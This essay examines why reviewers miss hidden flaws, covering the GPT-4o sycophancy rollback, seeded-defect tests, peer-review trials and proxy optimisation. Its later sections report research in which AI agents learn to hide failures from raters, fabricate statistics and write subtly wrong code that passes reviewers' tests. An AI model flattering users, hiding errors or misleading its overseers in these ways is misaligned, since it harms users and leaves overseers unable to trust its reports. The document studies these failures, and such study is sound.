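On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed review.

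Before the launch, automated evaluations of the model generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the staff who specialise in model behaviour said after talking to it that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

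This is mostly a case of an attribute that somebody noticed but the decision did not count. OpenAI valued the attribute, since its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured it, and a tester's unease counted for less than the A/B results. The fit is imperfect because the testers had noticed a symptom without naming the problem. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing. With a measurement to support them, the testers might have won the argument even under the old procedure.

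It is less clear which case applies to the users in the A/B test. Some may have mistaken flattery for an honest opinion, while others may have recognised it and enjoyed it. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. To separate them, one could show users two replies to their own question and ask which they prefer. One could then mark where one of the replies agrees with something false or praises a bad plan, and ask again. If users switch, their first preference depended on not seeing the fault.

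Some of the harm would not have shown up even then, because it comes later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little allowance for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can tell immediately whether a reply is pleasant, but may need months to find out whether regularly consulting an agreeable adviser has helped.

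### What to change in each case

If the attribute was hidden, the selector needs a better way to see it. Something as simple as a shelf tag can be enough when she could work out the answer herself but doesn't. Otherwise the remedy depends on why the attribute was hidden. How often reviewers then find the flaw has to be measured separately, because a maintainer who would reject a bug if told about it may still miss it most of the time.

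If the selector sees the attribute and doesn't value it, more measurement will not change her choice. Likewise, more disclosure would have done little for those investors before 2008 who ignored risks they could have seen. Others can still argue that she ought to value the attribute, but she may be right not to. The maintainer who never reads the log loses nothing when an entry disappears, but the support staff who answer calls about lost files may depend on that entry and should have a say in how much it is worth. A disclosure test limited to maintainers would have shown that they don't value the entry, but it would have missed the people who need it.

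If someone noticed the attribute but the decision didn't take it into account, the decision procedure has to change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

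Experienced testers may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out to be fine, so giving their impressions more weight could hold those updates back. OpenAI's account covers one case, chosen because the launch went wrong, in which the testers were right, so it cannot show how reliable such impressions are in general. A company could measure this by recording every objection before launch, including those it overrules, and later checking which ones predicted real problems.

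## Measuring what reviewers miss

The maintainer can measure how often she misses the data-loss bug by having someone plant it in some patches and counting how many of them she approves. A planted error is called a seeded defect. She can't work out her miss rate from past approvals, because she doesn't know which of the patches she approved had the bug.

### Planting known defects

Suppose a colleague who does no reviewing runs the test on the project's maintainers. He begins by listing the classes of flaw to measure, such as timing errors, changes that break other programs, and duplicated logic. It helps to separate classes by what a reviewer would have to know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which tested AI reviewers, separated textbook mistakes from code that is wrong only by the conventions of some field. One of its examples is a bug that nobody could recognize from the code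 alone. A program calls an aircraft in for maintenance only once it has passed both its limit on hours and its limit on cycles, although passing either should be enough.

Published checklists suggest further classes of error. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes papers that junior doctors review for practice. The organisers put ten errors in each paper by breaking reporting guidelines for medical studies.

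The colleague then collects patches that he has good reason to think are sound, plants one defect each in half of them, and puts them all in the ordinary review queue. He plants only one per patch because a reviewer who has found grounds for rejection may stop reading. He also checks that each defect causes the failure he intended. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) checked the hidden tests in a similar way in *Helpful or Harmful?*, their study of security patches. Correct patches had to pass the tests, and the original vulnerable code had to fail them.

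The maintainers may know that tests take place, but not which patches are tests. They get their normal time and tools. If they usually spend ten minutes on a patch, a test that allows an hour will measure a kind of review they never do. The colleague removes the defects before any test patch goes into the program.

For each class, he records the share of seeded defects that the maintainers find (the detection rate) and their complaints about flaws that aren't there (false alarms). He needs both, because a maintainer who rejects every patch has a perfect detection rate. The design of *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) allows both measurements. The researchers made about 30% of a set of AI answers wrong, left the rest correct, and recorded how accurately and quickly people judged the answers and how many they accepted.

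A reviewing aid can improve either the false-alarm rate or the rate of missed flaws while making the other worse. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to judge statements about data as more accurate when they came with citations. If an aid makes people more trusting in general, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws.

### From detection rate to flaw rate

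Because the maintainer preferred polished patches, 17.6% of the patches she chose had the data-loss bug. Suppose she now reviews each chosen patch before accepting it, catching half of these bugs and raising no false alarms. Out of 1,000 chosen patches, 176 have the bug. She rejects 88 of them and accepts the other 88 along with the 824 sound patches, so 9.6% of the 912 patches she accepts have the bug.

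This is her residual flaw rate, the share of accepted patches that still have the flaw after selection and review. If p is the flaw rate before review and d is the detection rate, then:

residual flaw rate = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

The rate is the share of patches that are flawed and accepted, divided by the share that are accepted. Catching half of the flawed patches doesn't quite halve the rate, because rejecting them also reduces the number accepted.

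False alarms raise the residual flaw rate. If she also rejects 20% of the sound patches, she accepts 659 sound ones and the same 88 flawed ones, so the rate is 11.8%. If she rejects half of the sound patches, the rate is 17.6% again, because her review is then no better than a coin toss.

An average detection rate can mislead if the planted defects are a different mix from the natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, spread them evenly over its categories and warns that natural errors may not be spread that way. Suppose the maintainers catch 90% of an easy class of bug and 10% of a hard class. If half the planted bugs are easy, the maintainers will appear to catch 50% of bugs. But if 80% of the generator's own bugs are hard, the maintainers will catch only 26% of the generator's bugs, and a flaw rate of 17.6% will fall only to 13.6%.

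Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the maintainers find 10 of 20 seeded defects, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which puts the residual flaw rate between about 6% and 13%. Finding no errors doesn't prove there are none. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) found no errors in 178 claims by an AI code-review system. If the claims were independent and fully checked, this would suggest a true error rate below about 2.1%. But all of them came from eight cases, and Kwon declines to give 2.1% as a limit. Because results from the same case or patch may be related, the colleague learns more from twenty patches with one defect each than from two patches with ten each.

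### Estimating the unseen defects from two reviewers

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many natural defects remain without planting artificial ones. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects in a large patch. Reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, including 6 of A's 12, so B seems to find about half of the defects. If B's 10 are half of the total, the patch has about 20. In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain unseen.

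This assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones. Suppose a patch has 10 easy defects, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 12 defects, and about 8 will be on both lists. The estimate is then about 17, when the patch has 40.

The undercount is worst when neither reviewer can see a whole class of defect. If A and B know nothing about file systems, adding 15 file-system bugs to the first patch will not change either list. They will still estimate 20 defects with 4 unseen, when there are actually 35 with 19 unseen. This case matters most for hidden attributes because two people with similar training and tools are likely to have the same blind spots, and their close agreement may be mistaken for thoroughness.

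Reviewers of scientific papers may have a blind spot of this kind. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several noted that an AI reviewer had found problems in a paper's code, and one commented, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". If neither of two human reviewers opens the code, comparing their reports won't reveal how many errors it contains. AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system. Comparing the systems' reports would not have revealed those seven, which the researchers knew about only because they had planted them.

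### Journal reviewers

Medical journals have used seeded defects for decades. *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reports a trial that mainly tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote a paper or have to sign their reports. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither blinding nor signing made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its performance didn't differ significantly either.

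Smith (1997) adds in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five of the errors and that 16% found none. Smith edited the BMJ, the medical journal whose paper the researchers had altered.

These counts may exaggerate how much the reviewers missed. Greenhalgh, who wrote to Times Higher Education to dispute an article by Smith, had been an unwitting reviewer in what appears to be the same experiment. She had told the journal that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to list more, but the journal never asked. By the study's count she missed at least five of the eight errors, yet her advice would have stopped the paper from being published. A test of maintainers should therefore record whether each one accepts the flawed patch, as well as how many flaws they list.

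In a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training had only a slight effect. The error they found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the study in the paper assigned patients to treatments unfairly. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

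If the maintainer's review caught 30% of data-loss bugs, finding none would lower her estimate of the chance that a proposal has one only from 17.6% to 13%. But the rates at which reviewers detect errors in medical papers may not apply to software, where she can at least run the code.

A paper's main finding can also affect how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference. If maintainers are similarly lenient with polished code, the detection rate for defects planted in plain patches will overestimate the rate for polished ones. The colleague should therefore plant most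 of his defects in the kind of patch she usually picks.

### People reviewing the work of AI systems

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied natural flaws. They had Llama 3.1 70B carry out eight analyses of marketing data and identified at least one flaw in each. Ten marketing and sales professionals then read plain-language descriptions of the methods and results. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8.

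The participants didn't find any of the flaws consistently, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of peaks in sales had ignored holidays, although people who work in marketing presumably know that holidays affect sales.

A second survey, with 18 people, tested whether the description's layout mattered. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten participants in the first survey noticed this. In the second, eight of nine noticed when the description set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. These groups are small, but the results suggest that how often reviewers notice a flaw depends partly on how the proposal is presented.

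Virk and Liu warned and paid their participants, so people at work may well find less. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT, and the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026), which draws on the diaries of 207 students, describes students who added AI-written code because it seemed to work and discovered the errors only when the program ran. It doesn't give a detection rate.

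Hidden tests can provide a more exact measure. In a pilot study, Biolo and colleagues asked eight doctoral students to repair security holes with and without an AI assistant. The students could see some of the tests, but others ran only after they submitted their repairs. The researchers counted "fake fixes", which leave the program working normally but fail a security test. They expected more with the assistant, but found none in 16 submissions with it and two in 16 without it. The pilot is too small to show a real difference, and it used an old model, GPT-4o mini. Participants also said the 20-minute limit was often too short without the assistant, so the main study will allow 30 minutes.

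### Reviewers who have already answered the question

A reviewer who has solved the problem herself is better able to notice what a proposal leaves out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and $3,000 for model usage. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

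The authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One question was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The other paper's reviewer complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. A second run of the first question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

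These authors had spent months on the questions. Ordinary conference reviewers may have only a few hours, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The study cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws. It also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because neither agent wrote a good paper that the authors might have wrongly rejected. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Since both papers were plainly poor, the study provides little evidence about whether experts would notice a subtle flaw in a paper that looked good.

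The research team also read the agents' logs and found five cases in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, so none reached the final papers. If it had missed one, a reviewer with only the paper might not have noticed. Such logs are often unavailable. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

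A maintainer could use the same approach by writing her own fix for a few bugs before she reads the agent's patches. If her fix handles two simultaneous saves and the patches don't, she will notice the omission. Writing her own fixes takes most of the time that the agent was supposed to save, so she could do this only for a sample of bugs.

### Flaws that nobody can plant

The colleague can plant only the kinds of flaw he has thought of. If the generator makes a kind of mistake that nobody on the project has imagined, a seeded test doesn't measure how often the maintainers would catch it, and a high detection rate for the planted kinds is no reason to assume a high rate for that one.

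Even within a class, planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. The colleague may put a bug where it looks out of place, whereas a generator's own bug may fit the surrounding code. Training can also make a model's errors harder to see, so a detection rate measured on last year's bugs may be too high for this year's. But planted defects may be harder to find if the colleague disguises them carefully. The little evidence available from medicine suggests that natural flaws are no easier to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is slightly below the rates for planted errors, but the kinds of error differ.

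The colleague can improve the test by planting bugs that the generator really made, taking ones that users reported after release and putting them back into patches like those that introduced them. These bugs will look natural, but they exclude every bug that nobody has noticed yet, so they will probably still be easier to find than the generator's other bugs.

Another method is to count later repairs, which doesn't require anyone to imagine the flaw in advance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined code changes at a company that had told its programmers to double their output. Within seven days of an AI-labelled change, the same programmer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature. Flaws that reviewers missed could explain the extra fixes but shouldn't lead to extra features,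 so these programmers were apparently busier in general. The study found no significant excess of bug fixes beyond this general increase.

The researchers call the result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the change that came before it. They also looked only 14 days ahead, too short a time to see most of the harm from duplicated logic or a data-loss bug that appears once a year.

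## How the training objective shapes what reviewers cannot see

If the maintainer neither selects against a bug nor catches it in review, it gets into her program at the rate the generator produces it. That rate depends on how training affects an attribute that nobody checks, and there are three main possibilities.

The generator may inherit the attribute from its training data. Suppose that a program must write the new copy of a file before deleting the old one, and that 5% of the human code in the training data does these steps in the wrong order. A model that imitates this code well will make the same mistake about 5% of the time, and will continue to do so unless later training affects the order.

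A hidden attribute may also change because it is correlated with something that training rewards. If raters like confident explanations, and the model tends to give them with patches that handle fewer unusual cases, then rewarding confidence will also make the patches less thorough. Sober calls this "selection of" an attribute, and it can just as easily improve the attribute.

Finally, training may push the attribute to an extreme because it competes with what training rewards. If an agent has limited time for each patch and is rewarded only for how fast the program runs, any time it spends protecting users' data leaves less time to make the program faster.

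One can predict which of these to expect by imagining a change in only the hidden attribute and working out how the reward would change. Putting the two steps in the right order doesn't change a reward for speed, so training for speed favours neither order directly. Moving ten minutes from data protection to speed raises the reward, so training favours that change. Drift is harder to predict because it depends on what else in the model's output varies with the attribute.

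### What to expect from each objective

A model trained by imitation inherits most hidden attributes from the text it imitates, because the objective covers every part of that text, including parts that no reviewer would notice. But a rare bug hardly affects how well the model predicts code overall, so a weak imitator may reproduce the look of expert code and still get its logic wrong more often than the experts did.

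RLHF rewards what raters perceive and like. Hidden attributes that have no effect on the rating may stay as they were or drift in either direction. If a worse value of a hidden attribute makes the output look better, training will favour that value.

Reinforcement learning on tests rewards passing them, so it may still reward attributes that the maintainer can't see. For example, a test that runs thousands of simultaneous saves penalises the data-loss bug even if no human reviewer could find it. Attributes are at risk when the tests leave them out and they take effort to get right, such as avoiding side effects on other programs.

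Engagement training rewards clicks or viewing time. Users have limited hours, so this objective competes with whatever else they might want from those hours, and we should expect it to push some attributes to extremes.

Developers usually begin with imitation and add other objectives later, so an attribute's inherited rate is only a starting point. Experiments are needed to measure how much later training changes that rate in real language models.

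### A proxy that leaves something out

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one way this can happen.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Each attribute has a lower bound, and all of them draw on a limited resource, so they can't all be maximized. The person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and that increases with each attribute it covers. The system changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound.

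An example with two attributes shows why. Suppose an agent has 64 minutes of computing time per patch, to divide between making the program fast and protecting users' data. Reaching level n of either attribute takes 2ⁿ minutes, so the limit is:

2^speed + 2^protection ≤ 64

Neither level can fall below 0. The maintainer values the sum of the two levels, but training rewards only speed. Suppose the agent starts at level 4 in both, and training first uses up the spare time and then takes time from protection.

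| Speed | Protection | Minutes used | Value to the maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 5.58 | 4 | 64 | 9.58 |
| 5.81 | 3 | 64 | 8.81 |
| 5.91 | 2 | 64 | 7.91 |
| 5.95 | 1 | 64 | 6.95 |
| 5.98 | 0 | 64 | 5.98 |

At first the maintainer benefits, because the agent had 32 unused minutes. After that, she loses four levels of protection and gains about 0.4 levels of speed, which leaves her worse off than at the start. The best division would have been level 5 in both speed and protection, for a value of 10.

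Training can't settle until protection reaches its minimum. If protection is at 2, for example, cutting it to 1.9 frees about 0.27 minutes, which is enough to raise speed from 5.907 to 5.913, and this increases the reward. The same argument works at any level of protection above the minimum.

The argument assumes that lowering the omitted attribute frees something that a rewarded attribute can use. If keeping the omitted attribute high uses no resources, training need not lower it. For example, writing the two file operations in the right order takes no longer than writing them in the wrong order, so training for speed gains nothing from the mistake. But the agent may need time to work out which order is right, and training could cut that time. The argument also assumes that training finds and exploits a gain as small as 0.006 levels, which real training may not do.

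Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The shared resource is users' limited attention. The proxy covers two of the four attributes. In their simulation, total value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two they chose. The numbers are invented, so this illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence about any real platform.

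A second theorem shows that, under a further condition, optimising the proxy will eventually take value below any chosen level, however low, if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the example, if protection could fall to −10, speed would end just below 6 and the maintainer's value would be about −4.

### Neth's conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) thinks the second theorem doesn't capture when proxies fail. He accepts the first theorem but points out that it covers only where optimisation ends in the long run, not how fast it gets there. Someone who stops at the second row of the table benefits from using the proxy.

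A high lower bound can also protect us. Suppose the operating system guarantees a protection level of at least 3 whatever the patch does. Training for speed then ends at the third row, with a value of 8.81, up from the 8 she started with. The second theorem applies only when the bound is low enough, and the bound may be too high.

Neth also objects to the theorem's further condition, which he calls Compactness. Roughly, it requires that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we eventually exceed the resource limit or fall below any given level of value. This rules out every utility function that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing could be worse for the maintainer than losing all her users' data, Compactness would fail, yet training for speed could still leave her with fast patches that lose data. Neth makes this point by squeezing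 an unbounded utility function into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks outcomes, and the proxy still fails in much the same way.

He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every outcome that is best by true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible outcome in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

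If Minimal Balance holds, fully optimising the proxy cannot give the best outcome, and if Actual Balance holds, the optimisation eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions hold in the table, where the best outcome has protection at 5 and the best she can get with protection at 0 is 5.98, less than her starting value of 8. But if the patches had started at level 2 in both attributes, for a value of 4, Actual Balance would fail and the same training would be an improvement.

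Actual Balance is easier to use because it requires only a ranking of outcomes. The maintainer can ask herself whether she would exchange her present patches for the fastest possible ones with no data protection, and she can answer without measuring protection. But she must have thought of data protection, and if her answer is no, she learns only about training taken to that extreme.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. In the example, developers would start rewarding protection once an extra minute spent on it did more good than one spent on speed. With small enough steps and no wasted time, this would bring the agent close to level 5 in both. Neth objects that somebody would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. This objection seems decisive to me for attributes that nobody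 can measure, but not for those that just take a lot of work to measure, since developers could check them occasionally. Stopping early requires less information, but somebody still has to notice that things are getting worse.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In RLHF, an attribute can be missing from the objective because the raters don't see it. They then have to guess, and the agent can learn to exploit their guesses. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log of messages. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

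The drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs more, say 1 extra point. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure. The average scores are then:

| What the agent does | True score | Score as the rater sees it |
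|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF rewards the last column, so it trains the agent to hide failures. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6, or about 83%. Even a rater who is 80% sure that a short log omits a failure would still train the agent to hide failures.

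Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a case where the trained agent looks better to raters than the truly best agent does, and raters overestimate it by more. They also define overjustification, where raters underestimate the trained agent by less than they do the best agent, but the trained agent sacrifices true performance to make a good impression.

A more suspicious rater can cause overjustification. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, and CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point, but the rater values this at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying CUDA openly at −2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

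If RLHF produces an agent that is not truly the best, and the best agent would not have received the top rating, at least one of these two problems must occur. An agent's rating equals its true score, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. The trained agent has a higher rating but a lower true score than the best agent, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees.

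A second example involves NumPy, a package that installs silently by default. When the simulated rater was 90% confident that silence meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation and let the rater assume the package was installed. When the rater was only 10% confident, the agent installed NumPy with a long log that the rater didn't want to read.

These agents had only a few possible actions, and the raters followed a formula, so the experiments mostly check the algebra. Real raters are less consistent and may learn what the agent tends to do. Lang and colleagues note that ratings would match true scores if raters knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it.

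Still, the example shows that training can change what a visible attribute indicates. The first rater thought there was a 50% chance that a log mentioning only the drivers omitted a failure. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, every such log omits one. For a maintainer who reads these logs, P(flaw | v) has risen to 100%, even though such logs used to be reassuring.

### Rewarding the part that one can measure

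Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test.

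One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful and helpful he is. Suppose the work is worthless to the owner without that care, and the builder must divide his attention between care and punctuality. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his attention into finishing on time. On a fixed wage, he will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so the owner can ask him to be careful. The best contract therefore has no bonus for punctuality, even though the owner values punctuality and can measure it.

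This depends on the two tasks competing. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the best bonus for test scores would be larger, because the bonus would encourage both. The tasks involved in writing a patch could also either help each other or compete. An agent that must understand the saving code to make it faster might find the data-loss bug, or it might speed up saving by removing a check that prevents the bug.

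For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to leave a skill as imitation training left it, without adding a reward for the part that developers can measure. The inherited habits then correspond to the work the builder does without a bonus. Developers would give up the early gains from the proxy, such as the rise from 8 to 9.58 in the table. They would also have to believe that the inherited habits are good enough, which is doubtful if human programmers often make the mistake in question.

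Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The people running a project could likewise assign self-contained calculations to an agent trained for speed and keep it away from the code that saves files. This would help only if they knew which parts of the program the hidden attribute depended on.

The theory fits some facts about workplaces. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. Firms might have other reasons for this, such as not wanting workers' pay to vary too much. In a later case, mortgage lenders before 2008 met the criteria that loan buyers measured but neglected what the buyers didn't check.

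### Thompson's evolved circuit

A search can also use attributes that nobody has thought of, unlike the neglected attributes discussed so far, which somebody could have named in advance. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) reports an experiment, first presented in 1996, in which artificial evolution designed a circuit on a reconfigurable chip.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. The tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell, and many people thought the task was impossible. A computer started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. Higher-scoring configurations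 had more offspring on average, with random mutations and some mixing between parents.

By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on Thompson's oscilloscope. He then worked out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any connected path to the output. But the circuit performed worse when he held constant the outputs of certain cells that had no such path. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

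Designers of digital circuits normally avoid relying on such effects. The score neither required nor penalised them, and evolution kept them because they helped to separate the tones. Unlike in the case of speed and data protection, the hidden attribute helped to produce what the score rewarded instead of competing with it. An engineer who checked the circuit diagram would probably have concluded that the unconnected cells did nothing, but removing them would have made the circuit worse.

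Thompson did find and close one shortcut. Circuits that passed their input straight to their output got a small score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and evolution got stuck on them. He adjusted the scoring formula so that such circuits got zero. He made no similar adjustment for the stray physical effects, since he wanted evolution to be free to use the chip's real behaviour. But the score came from a small corner of a chip in his laboratory, so it did not favour circuits that would also work on a different chip or at a different temperature.

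## Experiments on unseen attributes in trained models

A finished model's flaw rate doesn't show whether inheritance, drift or competition produced the flaws, so researchers can learn more by comparing a model before and after a stage of training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for two models with 7 billion parameters each, which are small compared with leading models.

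### Reviewers before and after RLHF

One model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Both first learned to imitate example solutions. RLHF then trained them to score highly on an automatic stand-in for human approval.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, which are trained to predict human judgements. A task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about questions like those in the task, and a general one learned from users' preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest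 tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with reviewers' judgements almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts against answers from people who had no time limit and an average of 34 tests per program.

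| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Reviewers did not become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

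A similar change would hurt the maintainer even if her generator's flaw rate stayed the same. Suppose that 17.6% of the patches she chooses have the data-loss bug and that she raises no false alarms. Her residual flaw rate is then 5.9% if her review lets through 29.6% of the buggy patches, and 9.3% if it lets through 47.9%.

### How the outputs misled reviewers

Before RLHF, the reading model often gave poor arguments for wrong answers. It might quote irrelevant text, or switch from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence fitted the answer better. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

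Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The new programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

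Wen and colleagues also trained both models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the harm came from the imperfect reward rather than from RLHF in general. With the imperfect reward, the models stayed about as correct as before, but their errors became harder to spot because less obvious errors earned more reward.

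### The missing passages

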